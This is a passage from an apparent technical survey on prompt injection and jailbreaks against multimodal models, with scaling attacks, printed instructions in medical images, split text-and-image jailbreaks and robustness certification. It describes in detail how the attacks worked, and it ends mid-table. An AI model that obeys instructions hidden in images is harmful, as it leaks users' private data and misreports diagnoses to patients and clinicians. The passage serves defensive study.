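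The main test used 300 images and four commercial models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack counted as successful if the model's description left out the hidden words when the image was 512 × 512 pixels but included them after the image was shrunk. The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 × 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 × 128 and 5.60% at 336 × 336.

Few services would shrink a picture to 64 × 64, and Zhao, Ji and colleagues describe that size as a stress test. But the decline may understate the risk at larger sizes, because they selected their generator's training images by whether the words became readable at 64 × 64 and did not try to optimise the attack for 336 × 336. The test measured what models could read at full size, so it does not show that a person would miss the words.

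ScaleGuard, a defence against these attacks, compares the text a model finds in the full-size image with the text it finds in nine smaller versions, and rejects the image if words consistently appear only in the smaller ones. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any of 70 harmless images. The rate fell from 42.5% to 15.0% for images from a generator retrained to evade ScaleGuard. The model must read every image ten times, which would be expensive for a busy service.

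### Four links in the theft

The calendar theft had four steps. The scaler turned a harmless picture into one that contained instructions, the encoder read them correctly, the language backbone followed them, and the Zapier tool ran without user confirmation. A failure at any step would have prevented the theft.

At the first step, the service could have refused oversized images instead of shrinking them, as Trail of Bits recommends. A user with a large photograph would have to shrink it before uploading it, and could look at the result. An antialiasing scaler would have made it much harder to hide the instructions at full size. Trail of Bits also recommends showing users the image that the model receives, even in command-line tools. With a preview, the user could have noticed the instructions and stopped. A preview would help less with an agent that opens images on web pages by itself, since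 nobody looks at each one.

At the second step, an encoder too weak to read the words would also have prevented the theft, but it would be useless for documents and screenshots. Hardening the encoder against perturbations would not have helped, because the downscaled image contains legible text. Quiring and colleagues similarly argue that scaling attacks would work even on image classifiers that withstood every adversarial perturbation.

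The backbone could have treated the words as part of a picture to describe, although language models tend to follow instructions wherever they appear in the context. Zhao, Ji and colleagues found that a model can read hidden text without acting on it. They put their images on web pages and had two AI agents use those pages. The agent running Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.00%, compared with 2.33% at baseline. The agent running GPT-4o reported it in 30.33% of cases and took a relevant harmful action in 3.67%, compared with 1.67% at baseline. With 300 cases, the increases in harmful actions amount to five and six cases, so the images had at most a small effect on the agents' actions.

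Gemini CLI could have asked for permission at the last step. A user who had only asked about a picture would then have seen a request to email their calendar data to an unfamiliar address. This protection depends on the user reading the request, and people who approve dozens of routine actions a day may stop reading the requests.

### Which link was weakest

If "weakest" means easiest to exploit, the scaler is the best candidate. An attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the output size, not the model's weights or gradients. Quiring and colleagues note that common software offers so few options that an attacker can find the right one in a handful of attempts.

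All four steps were necessary, so it is harder to name the one that determined the outcome. Comparing products gives some indication. Trail of Bits got hidden instructions past the scaler in every product it listed, but stealing data also requires a tool that can access private data and send it out. With Gemini CLI, the Zapier connection supplied that tool and the trust setting removed the last check.

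The missing confirmation was probably the most important flaw to fix. Fixing the scaler closes one route, but the same instructions could arrive in an email, on a web page or as visible text in an image. Requiring approval for sensitive actions can interrupt the theft whichever route the attacker takes. Trail of Bits similarly regards secure system design as the strongest defence and says that text in an image should never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit consent.

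The encoder was not the weakest link in any of the three senses. It worked as its developers intended, and the attack relied on that.

### What Google and Zapier changed

Trail of Bits did not report a response from any of the companies or a fix for the attack. Some relevant protections existed before its demonstration. In June 2025, Google (2025) listed Gemini's defences against prompt injection, including a filter for suspicious links and a system that asks users to confirm risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. In the demonstration, Zapier's configuration set Gemini CLI not to ask for confirmation. The sample configuration in Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI*, a guide to connecting outside tools, has the trust setting switched off.

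By July 2026, Zapier was telling Gemini CLI users to connect by typing a command and then logging in. Logging in confirms that the user wants the connection, but not that they want each later action. If the connection still approves actions automatically, instructions hidden in an image could trigger them.

Google's other main protection for Gemini CLI is sandboxing, which confines the agent's commands to an isolated part of the user's computer. According to SC Media, Google described sandboxing as central to its security model when it responded to a separate data-theft flaw, which it fixed in July 2025. Tracebit, which found that flaw, pointed out that sandboxing was off by default. Even when switched on, it would probably not have protected the calendar data, because the data was in an online account and left through a service the user had authorised.

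### Other preprocessing steps

Software often changes an input in ways other than resizing before a model receives it. The abstract of a talk at Black Hat Europe 2025, a security conference, lists audio transformations and dithering among the other steps that attackers can use for prompt injection. Dithering imitates shades that a file format lacks by mixing dots of the colours it has, so, like resizing, it changes individual pixels in a predictable way. The abstract gives no results for either audio transformations or dithering.

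Aliasing can also occur in sound. Qwen2-Audio works with 16,000 values per second, which can represent pitches up to 8,000 hertz. If software reduced a recording with 48,000 values per second by keeping every third one, a tone at 15,000 hertz, which many older people cannot hear, would become an easily audible tone at 1,000 hertz. Well-designed audio software prevents this by filtering out the high pitches first, just as a good image scaler averages pixels before discarding them.

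The talk's proposed remedies include showing users the processed image and using the action-selector pattern, in which the model can only choose actions from a fixed list. This pattern would limit the harm from instructions hidden in images or sound, as long as no action on the list could send private data to a stranger.

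## Instructions the encoder reads correctly

In the calendar theft, software had to shrink the picture before the instructions became legible. An attacker can also print legible instructions on the picture. This requires no gradients or knowledge of the model, and it works only if the encoder reads the words correctly.

Such an attack is a prompt injection under the usual definitions. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) put prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* describes it as user input that alters a model's intended behaviour. This definition applies whether or not an encoder makes a mistake, and it also covers jailbreaks. The security company Invicti, writing about the same list, includes instructions hidden in images, audio or video,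 and calls them a mostly undefended attack route.

### Tumours described as healthy tissue

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) used images from 18 cancer patients, each showing a visible tumour confirmed by tissue examination. Nine were CT, MRI or ultrasound images of the liver, and the others were photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and microscope slides. The researchers asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template. The attacker's sentence told the model to name the organ but state that it looked healthy.

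They typed this sentence into the prompt, printed it on the same picture as the scan, or printed it on a separate picture that they sent first. The printed text came in three versions: large and clear (font size 14), small (size 6), and faint, with dark grey letters (23 on a scale from 0 to 255) on a nearly black background (6 on the same scale).

The study counts 594 attacks on four commercial models. A physician judged whether each answer missed the tumour.

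| Model | Tumours missed without injection | Tumours missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These models date from 2024 and missed many tumours even without an attack, but the increase in misses under attack was statistically significant for all four. Results for each image type are less certain because the images of each type came from only three patients. Clusmann and colleagues describe the small and faint text as hard for people to notice, but report no test with human observers.

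Small and faint text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On the Claude models, faint text worked much less well. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of tumours when the text was clear and 14% when it was faint, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% and 33%. The most likely reason is that the Claude models were protected by their inability to read the faint letters.

The researchers also tried two defences. One added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model to follow the highest ethical standards. The other had a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first copy's answer. Neither defence worked on three of the models. The second may have failed because the checker received the same image with the same instruction on it. But the ethical reminder cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

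That result helps show where the failure occurs. Anthropic has not published the model's architecture, but if the encoder, like Qwen2.5-VL's, does not receive the prompt, the reminder must have taken effect in the backbone.

### Did the models perceive the scene correctly?

Some answers in the oncology study reported no abnormalities but added that the model had ignored them as instructed. The physician counted these answers as harmless because a reader would know that something was missing. The answers suggest that the model had read the instruction correctly and left something out because of it.

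Zhang, Qadir and colleagues interpret their own results differently in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026). They gave four models 100 clips of surgery and endoscopy, with tasks such as finding a needle or a polyp. The table shows how often the models answered correctly without an attack, with misleading text in the prompt, and with misleading text on screen throughout the clip.

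| Model | No injection | Typed injection | On-screen injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

In a further test on ten clips of visible bleeding, the researchers put the words "No bleeding detected" on the screen and asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro made all of these assessments correctly without the text. With it, accuracy fell to 73–90% on the four questions about the blood and to 77% on the verdict. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues conclude that the injection disrupts perception as well as the final decision.

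But the backbone also writes the intermediate assessments after it has received the on-screen text. Its statement that no blood is flowing may therefore simply follow from the on-screen claim that there is no bleeding. To test whether the text changes perception itself, researchers could train a classifier to detect bleeding from the encoder's vectors, then run it on clips with and without the text. Qwen2.5-VL's public weights would allow this.

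The on-screen text in this test was also a false statement rather than a command. It resembled a reading from another instrument, and one disguised version imitated device information. A backbone that never followed instructions in images could still treat it as true. Protecting a surgical assistant would therefore also require a way to decide which on-screen text to trust, since genuine readings appear on the same display.

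### Why a more robust encoder would not help

A guarantee of robustness for an encoder E usually has this form:

‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ ≤ κ, whenever |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Here κ is a small number, so slight changes to the image x can only slightly change the vectors. Black letters on a white background change pixel values by nearly the full range of 255, far beyond any perturbation budget developers train against. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to them.

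The faint text in the oncology study is a borderline case because its letters differ from the background by 17 levels, one more than the common budget of 16/255. An encoder with a strong enough guarantee at 17/255 would have to ignore the letters, which would stop that version of the attack. It would also have to ignore any other detail that faint, possibly including a tumour that differs only slightly from the surrounding tissue. The attacker could also switch to small, clear letters, which worked about as well on two of the four models.

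Robustness may even help the attacker when the encoder can read the text. The guarantee holds for every image x, including one that already carries an instruction. If compression, camera noise or a defender's filter changes each pixel value by less than ε, the encoder must still produce nearly the same vectors, so the instruction reaches the backbone intact. An encoder that reads better would also remove the accidental protection the Claude models seem to have had against faint text.

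### The same request typed, pictured and spoken

Most comparisons between text, images and speech use jailbreaks. FigStep, the attack that a hardened encoder barely weakened in LLaVA, showed in 2023 that models would answer harmful requests shown as pictures of text, even when they refused the same requests typed. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that an attacker who keeps trying random variations of a request can jailbreak models through text, images or speech. Neither result shows how much the form of a request matters when its content stays the same.

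Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, held the content fixed. They converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, including typed text, pictures of text and synthetic speech, and used software to check that the pictures and recordings contained the right words. They also asked each model to describe what it had received, and scored only the inputs it understood:

harmful-answer rate = (understood requests that received a harmful answer) / (all understood requests).

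Without this condition, a model that could not read a picture would appear safe.

One open model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, gave harmful answers to 15.6% of the typed requests. When the researchers moved the harmful phrase into a picture and typed an instruction that referred to it, the rate rose to 62.3%. When they put the phrase in a recording instead, the rate was 49.8%.

Putting the whole request into one form had much less effect. The model's rate averaged 17.6% across typed text, pictures, video and speech, each used alone. If that average weights the four forms equally, the three other than typed text averaged about 18.3%, barely more than typed text. Splitting a request between typed text and another input therefore seems to matter more for this model than switching from text to pictures or sound. Ten of the 11 models tested gave harmful answers more often when typed text accompanied another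 input than when the request used a single form. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 6.8% to 19.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 7.3% to 9.3%.

Speech is not always less safe than text. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared answers to the same prompts when typed and spoken. Microsoft's Phi-4 tended to give slightly more toxic answers to speech, while a Qwen2 model gave slightly more toxic answers to text.

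*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models and two commercial ones on 972 pairs of harmful requests. In each pair, one version was typed and the other was divided between a picture and text. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Typed request | Picture and text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% |
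| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

A model might refuse less often because the picture makes the harmful intent harder to recognise. To check this, Zhang, Li and colleagues asked two commercial models whether the versions in each pair had the same intent, and each model answered yes for at least 97% of the harmful pairs. When the open models did not refuse, between 83% and 98% of their answers addressed the harmful request at least partly, which suggests that in most cases they had recognised the request.

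### Training that does not carry over, or no boundary between data and instructions

Developers do much of their safety training on text, and what a model learns there may not fully carry over to other inputs. Another possible cause is that models do not separate instructions from the material they are supposed to process, whatever form it takes. Jain and colleagues similarly attribute injections through images and sound to models' general tendency to follow instructions.

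Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the first explanation inside the backbone. They took the average internal vector for harmful typed requests that a model had refused, μ_refused, and the average for safe typed requests, μ_safe. The difference gives a direction associated with refusal:

d = (μ_refused − μ_safe) / ‖μ_refused − μ_safe‖.

They then gave each of the four open models harmless requests with images and added a multiple of d to the model's internal vector at one layer. The models refused 68–92% of these requests. Adding a vector of the same length in the opposite direction, or at right angles to d, produced refusals at most 18% of the time.

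The part of the backbone that learned to refuse typed requests therefore still works when there is an image, but harmful requests with images often fail to activate it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful typed requests had internal vectors far enough along d to be associated with refusal, compared with 43% of the versions with images. When the researchers trained the four models to move the remaining vectors past that point, average refusal of harmful requests with images rose to 99%. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also found that such directions work on images and video, though how well depends on the model and layer.

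A picture may not need to contain anything harmful to affect refusals. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared typed requests alone with the same requests plus a plain white image. It also tested adding an ordinary photograph or a long passage of neutral text, which helps separate the effect of an image from the effect of a longer input.

Training experiments also suggest that safety carries over only in part. Pan and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o-2.6 on a text-only safety dataset, then on one with images and text, starting from the original model each time. These are the rates of harmful answers:

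| Safety training | Typed request | Phrase in a picture | Phrase in speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% |
| Text only | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% |
| Images and text | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% |

Text-only training reduced harmful answers by 63% for typed requests, but by only 35% for images and 46% for speech. Training with images reduced harmful answers to speech more than text-only training did, although it included no audio. The two datasets and training methods differed in other ways, so images may not account for the whole improvement.

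Making the internal vectors for text and speech more alike could carry the safety training across, but *The Alignment Curse* (2026) argues that it would carry jailbreaks across too. Let P_text and P_audio be the distributions of a model's internal vectors for typed and spoken versions of the same requests, and suppose that the divergence between them, KL(P_audio ‖ P_text), is at most δ. If the answer depends only on these vectors, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives:

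|Pr(harmful answer, spoken) − Pr(harmful answer, typed)| ≤ √(δ/2).

With δ = 0.02, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A jailbreak that works 60% of the time as text must work at least 50% of the time as speech. The same limit applies to refusals, so a model that refuses 90% of harmful typed requests must refuse at least 80% of the spoken ones. Similar vectors therefore make a model's behaviour more consistent between text and speech, which improves safety only if the model already handles text well.

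These results support the first explanation for jailbreaks. The medical studies fit the second better, because typed and displayed injections were similarly harmful. However, in the oncology study, the typed sentence was part of the user's own prompt. Nothing in the input indicated that it came from someone else, so following it does not show a failure to separate data from instructions.

A better test would put the same instruction in a letter that the user asks the model to summarise, and supply the letter as typed text, a scanned page and a recording. If the model followed the instruction equally often in all three forms, it would be failing to separate data from instructions in general. If it ignored the instruction in the typed letter but followed it in the scan and the recording, its training to ignore such instructions in text probably had not carried over to images and audio. Researchers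 could then use typed letters alone to train the model to ignore such instructions, and repeat the test. An equal improvement in all three forms would mean that developers can teach the distinction through text alone.

### Injection rates for current models

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed injection figures, but it groups them by the agent's task rather than by whether the instruction arrives as text, an image or sound. The closest figures for screenshots are for agents that operate a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a single injection attempt against such an agent succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, attacks never succeeded, even without safeguards.

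If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 86% of the time. The lower success rate after 200 attempts suggests that nearly every attempt failed in some scenarios, while other scenarios were easy to exploit. The use of images might explain part of the gap between the graphical interface and the coding environment, but the tasks also differed.

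Safeguards have made a larger difference for agents that browse the web. In an Anthropic test that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, the success rate against Opus 4.5 fell from 8.0% without safeguards to 1.4% with the newest ones. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were an independent random sample of possible attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

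According to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every reported injection test. But in tests of agents without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Resistance to injected instructions and refusal of malicious requests can therefore change independently, which is a reason to test them separately.

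None of these figures is specific to words printed in a photograph or spoken in a recording. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 divides its tests into coding, computer use and browser use. A browser agent may receive a page as text as well as screenshots, so a low rate in the browser tests does not show how the model would treat a sentence printed on a CT scan. A hospital considering one of these models would have to run an experiment like Clusmann and colleagues' to find out.

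## What a security argument built from parts would have to prove

The success rates in the preceding sections come from attacks that people have tried. A security proof would have to cover every attack of a stated kind, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers cannot test a multimodal model on every possible image, so they would have to prove a property of each component and then combine the results.

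### Guarantees that have to chain

Engineers who verify vehicles and software use assume-guarantee reasoning for this. According to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), it divides the verification of a large system into checks on single components, using assumptions about the rest of the system. A component's guarantee holds only if its input meets a certain condition, so whatever supplies that input has to guarantee the condition. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) writes a guarantee and its assumption as a triple ⟨A, M, P⟩, meaning that if assumption A holds for everything around component M, then property P holds.

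That paper separates a vehicle's controller and dynamics, which established methods can analyse, from its camera and neural network, which are much harder to analyse precisely. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) estimates a network's errors from recorded data for each kind of environment. It then bounds the probability that a system for guiding aircraft along taxiways makes an error, however the environment varies. Such a bound would not hold against an attacker, who chooses images because they cause errors.

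For a stitched model with encoder E, projector P and a language backbone, the argument against small perturbations needs three statements:

‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ ≤ r, for every clean image x and every allowed perturbation δ;

‖P(u) − P(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖, for any two encoder outputs u and v;

the backbone's answer is safe for every input within Kr of P(E(x)).

If the projector is a single linear layer, K is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. If r is 0.5 and K is 3, no allowed perturbation can move the backbone's input by more than 1.5. The argument is then complete if the backbone is safe within 1.5 of every clean input.

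If researchers could prove the backbone safe only within a distance of 1.2, the argument would fail. The model might still be secure, because the condition on the backbone covers every vector within the given distance, including many that no image can produce.

The backbone is also the hardest part to prove anything about, because a safe answer has no mathematical definition, unlike an aircraft's position on a taxiway, which is a number. Jain and colleagues write that certification suits individual perception components best, and that certifying how a model combines inputs, generates text and follows instructions remains challenging. Most published proofs therefore concern the encoder.

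### How far a small change can travel

LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes images of 336 × 336 pixels with three colour values each, or 338,688 numbers. If an attacker changes every number by 4/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation's Euclidean length is:

√338,688 × 4/255 ≈ 582 × 0.0157 ≈ 9.1.

The obvious way to find r is to bound how much the encoder can magnify this length. A function f has a Lipschitz bound L if ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all inputs, and K is such a bound for the projector. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest method for a whole network, finding a bound for each component and adding or multiplying them. For example, part of a transformer layer computes an update and adds it to the input. If the update can change by at most half as much as the input, the bound for that step is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

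If each layer can stretch a difference by at most a factor of 1.5, 24 layers can stretch it by at most 1.5²⁴, or about 16,800. A perturbation of length 9.1 could then move the output by up to about 154,000. CLIP scales its summary vectors to length 1 before comparing them with text, and two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so this bound doesn't rule out any possible change in the output. To bring the bound below 2, each layer would have to shrink differences by about 6% on average.

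Even 1.5 per layer is optimistic for an ordinary encoder. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that standard self-attention, through which patches exchange information, has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs. Developers would have to replace it with a modified version to get one.

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with modified attention and limits on their weights. These were text models, but they show how much a small bound can reduce accuracy. With a bound below 10, a model with 145 million parameters predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. A constrained model matched the ordinary one only when its bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

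Such a bound is so large partly because it assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as possible, and in the direction that the next layer stretches most. On one batch of text, the largest internal value in the model with this bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. But they measured this on ordinary text, and an attacker would look for the worst case.

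### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives tighter guarantees because it does not go through the network layer by layer. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs a classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has probability p, no perturbation shorter than R can change the majority:

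R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in 2019. The result holds because noisy copies of an image and noisy copies of a slightly altered image are mostly the same pictures, so the two votes cannot differ much. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, a perturbation of length 0.25 can reduce the majority's share to 91% at worst, and a perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce it to 63%. The share could reach 50% at a length of 0.58, which is the certified radius.

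That radius is about a sixteenth of 9.1. Spread evenly over a 336 × 336 image, it allows a change of only 0.25/255 per value, a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. More samples would help only a little. If all 10,000 noisy copies gave the same answer, the radius at 99.9% confidence would still be about 0.8. Certifying a radius of 9.1 with p = 0.99 would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.9, almost four times the full range from black to white.

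A certificate of radius 9.1 would also cover perturbations that an attacker limited to 4/255 per value cannot make, such as turning a few dozen values from black to white and leaving the rest unchanged.

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided chaining guarantees by applying the method to a complete VLM, LLaVA 1.6. They kept a harmful request fixed, added noise to the accompanying image, and had another language model label each answer harmful or harmless, which turned free text into a vote between two classes. The average certified radius was similar to those for image classifiers. For at least one request the method certified nothing, because most of the model's answers were harmful even without an attack.

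Certification was also slow, taking about 38 seconds per request on four data-centre GPUs with 1,000 noisy copies. Using 100 copies reduced the time to 2.8 seconds, but the radius was only about half of what 10,000 copies gave.

Seferis and colleagues prove that the certificate still holds when the labelling model makes mistakes, as long as it errs less than half the time. But they assume that it mislabels harmless and harmful answers at the same rate. Suppose it labels every harmless answer correctly but misses a fifth of the harmful ones. If only 40% of the VLM's answers were harmless, the labelling model would count 52% as harmless, so most answers would appear safe when most were harmful.

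Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the encoder alone, which is closer to the first statement in the chain. Their smoothed encoder, Ē, returns the average of the encoder's vectors over many noisy copies. If S is (1 + c)/2, where c is the average cosine similarity between the noisy and clean vectors, then:

cos(Ē(x + δ), E(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ‖δ‖/σ) − 1.

For example, with c = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the similarity stays at or above 0.5 for any perturbation of length up to 0.49. A similarity of 0.5 allows the vector to turn by up to 60 degrees. By this standard, the average certified radius was 0.455 for a CLIP encoder and 0.514 for SigLIP 2. Without the two small networks added to remove noise and correct the vectors, the radii were 0.101 and 0.134.

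Conservative mathematics explains only part of the gap between 0.455 and 9.1. When Xia and colleagues attacked the protected CLIP encoder directly, 98% of images kept a similarity above 0.5 at a perturbation length of 2, but only 5.4% did at a length of 8.

They also put smoothed encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B and attacked it at 16/255, far beyond the certified radius, so these are test results, not guarantees. The table shows results for one attack on captioning. TeCoA is another encoder hardened by adversarial training.

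| Encoder in LLaVA | Correct captions, clean | Similarity of attacked to clean vectors | Correct captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 92% | 0.388 | 1% |
| FARE | 85% | 0.504 | 19% |
| TeCoA | 76% | 0.674 | 21% |
| Smoothed ordinary CLIP | 92% | 0.587 | 65% |

TeCoA's vectors moved least, yet the model with TeCoA described far fewer attacked images correctly than the model with the smoothed encoder. Xia and colleagues suggest that adversarial training shifts an encoder's vectors away from those the rest of the model expects, and that attacks worsen the mismatch. Similarities from different encoders may not be directly comparable, but the result suggests that a small r helps only if the backbone can also interpret the vectors.

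Xia and colleagues did not try to certify all of LLaVA because they thought it would be too difficult and require too much computation. In most of their experiments, the guarantee covers the encoder's summary vector, but LLaVA reads the patch vectors. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) extends certification from pixel changes to changes in an object's shape, size or style.

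### What a stable encoder leaves open

Even a complete proof of the three statements would cover only what happens once the image reaches the encoder. The user may have seen a different image from the one the encoder receives, as in the calendar theft. The argument therefore also needs a guarantee about preprocessing, for example that the downscaled image contains no readable text absent from the original.

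The proof also assumes that the model's answer to every clean image is safe, and a legible instruction in an image breaks that assumption without any perturbation. Someone would have to prove separately that text in an image can't start an action the user did not request. This depends on the backbone and the software around it, and no value of r or K implies it.

Inputs that are harmless separately can be harmful together. "How much of this would it take?" is an ordinary question with a photograph of flour but a dangerous one with a photograph of poison. A filter that approves 1,000 texts and 1,000 images individually makes 2,000 checks, but those inputs can form a million text-image pairs. Seferis and colleagues' certificates have the same limit, because each covers one image with one fixed request.

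Small perturbations also add up across inputs. If an image and a recording can each shift their part of the backbone's input by 1.5, the whole input can shift by √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1. A proof that the backbone is safe for shifts of up to 1.5 would not cover an attacker who alters both.

Finally, the proof applies to one version of the model. If a developer leaves the encoder alone but retrains the projector, K might rise from 3 to 4. With r still at 0.5, the backbone's input could then move by 2 instead of 1.5. The clean inputs would change too, so even the old guarantee within 1.5 would refer to vectors the model no longer produces. Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments suggest that such differences matter in practice, since one extra stage of projector training stopped a jailbreak image from transferring. A developer would have to repeat the later parts of the proof for every release.

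### Tracing an attack through an agent

Since nobody can yet prove the full chain, developers can measure how far attacks get through it. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, did this for agents that shop and browse on a user's behalf. They draw the agent as a graph in which each node is a component and each edge carries one component's output to the next. Every edge gets a weight:

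λ(e) = the average of AdvIn(c) over the outputs c that pass along edge e.

AdvIn(c) is 1 if a later component that followed c perfectly would carry out the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise. If 80% of a captioner's descriptions contain the attacker's goal, its outgoing edge has a weight of 0.8. If the model that chooses actions then follows half of those descriptions, its own outgoing edge has a weight of 0.4.

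The attacker in their main tests was a seller who could alter one product photograph by up to 16/256 per value. The photograph took up less than 5% of the page. In 200 tasks on copies of shopping, classified-advertising and forum sites, an agent built on GPT-4o produced these results:

| Attack | Captions with the attacker's goal | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| On a separate captioner, using its weights | 92% | 31% |
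| On public CLIP encoders, GPT-4o writes the captions | 38% | 19% |
| On public CLIP encoders, no captions | – | 10% |
| Instruction typed into the product listing | – | 40% |

The captioner was the easiest component to exploit, but GPT-4o stopped about two thirds of the attacks that got past it. An older model, GPT-4V, let far more through, and the overall attack success rate was 67%. Developers had added the captioner to make the agent more capable, and it gave an attacker with a photograph almost as much influence as one who could type text.

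An edge's weight is an upper limit on the attack's success, whatever components come later, as long as the attacker doesn't also target one of them. Developers can therefore replace the model that chooses actions without measuring the captioner again. But the limit applies only to the attacks that Wu and colleagues tried, whereas a bound on r would also apply to untested ones. A better attack on CLIP encoders could raise the 38%.

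Measuring the weights does not make an agent less useful, but acting on them can. Telling GPT-4o to distrust inconsistent text did not help, and having it paraphrase the text first reduced the attack success rate only from 31% to 27.5%. Asking GPT-4o to describe every image separately and overrule the captioner brought the captioner attack's success rate close to zero, but each image needed another call to the model, and 70% of the pages had more than ten images. An attacker could also switch to the CLIP attack, which corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own captions.

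### Two checks that use the same encoder

Developers often add a second check in the hope that it will catch what the first one misses. Suppose each check misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. If both use the same encoder and fail on the same images, they miss 10% together, and the second check adds nothing. In general, for two checks that each miss a share p of attacks, with correlation ρ between their mistakes:

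share missed by both = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 5.5%, more than five times what independence would suggest.

Developers cannot safely estimate the correlation between two checks' failures from ordinary errors. The checks might make unrelated mistakes on everyday photographs, but an attacker who knows about them can search for an image that fools both. A shared encoder makes the search easier, because one distortion of its output reaches both checks.

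Wu and colleagues found that a second check can help or hurt, depending on its input. They added an evaluator, a model that reviews what the agent did and can tell it to try again. The evaluator lowered the attack's success rate from 31% to 25% when it had a clean caption of the altered photograph, but raised the rate to 36% when it had the same corrupted caption as the agent. With the corrupted caption, it approved more of the attacker's actions, rejected some correct ones, and gave advice that led the agent towards the attacker's goal.

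A component that scored possible actions also lowered the rate with clean captions, to 26%, and raised it with corrupted ones, to 38%. Each of these changes amounts to 10 to 14 of the 200 tasks, so their exact size is uncertain. But both components made the agent safer when their captions were clean and less safe when they were corrupted. A security argument would therefore have to list what the checks share, including encoders, captioners and preprocessing software, before multiplying their error rates.

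### Treating the encoder's output as untrusted

A different kind of argument assumes nothing about the encoder. In assume-guarantee notation, A becomes a condition that is always true, and ordinary software has to guarantee P even if the attacker chooses every word the model reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) presents six designs based on this idea. The paper states that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

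The paper is mostly about text, but its reasoning also applies to images and sound because the designs limit what a model's output can do rather than what goes into the model. The table summarises each design's guarantees and drawbacks.

| Design | What injected instructions cannot do | What they can still do | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
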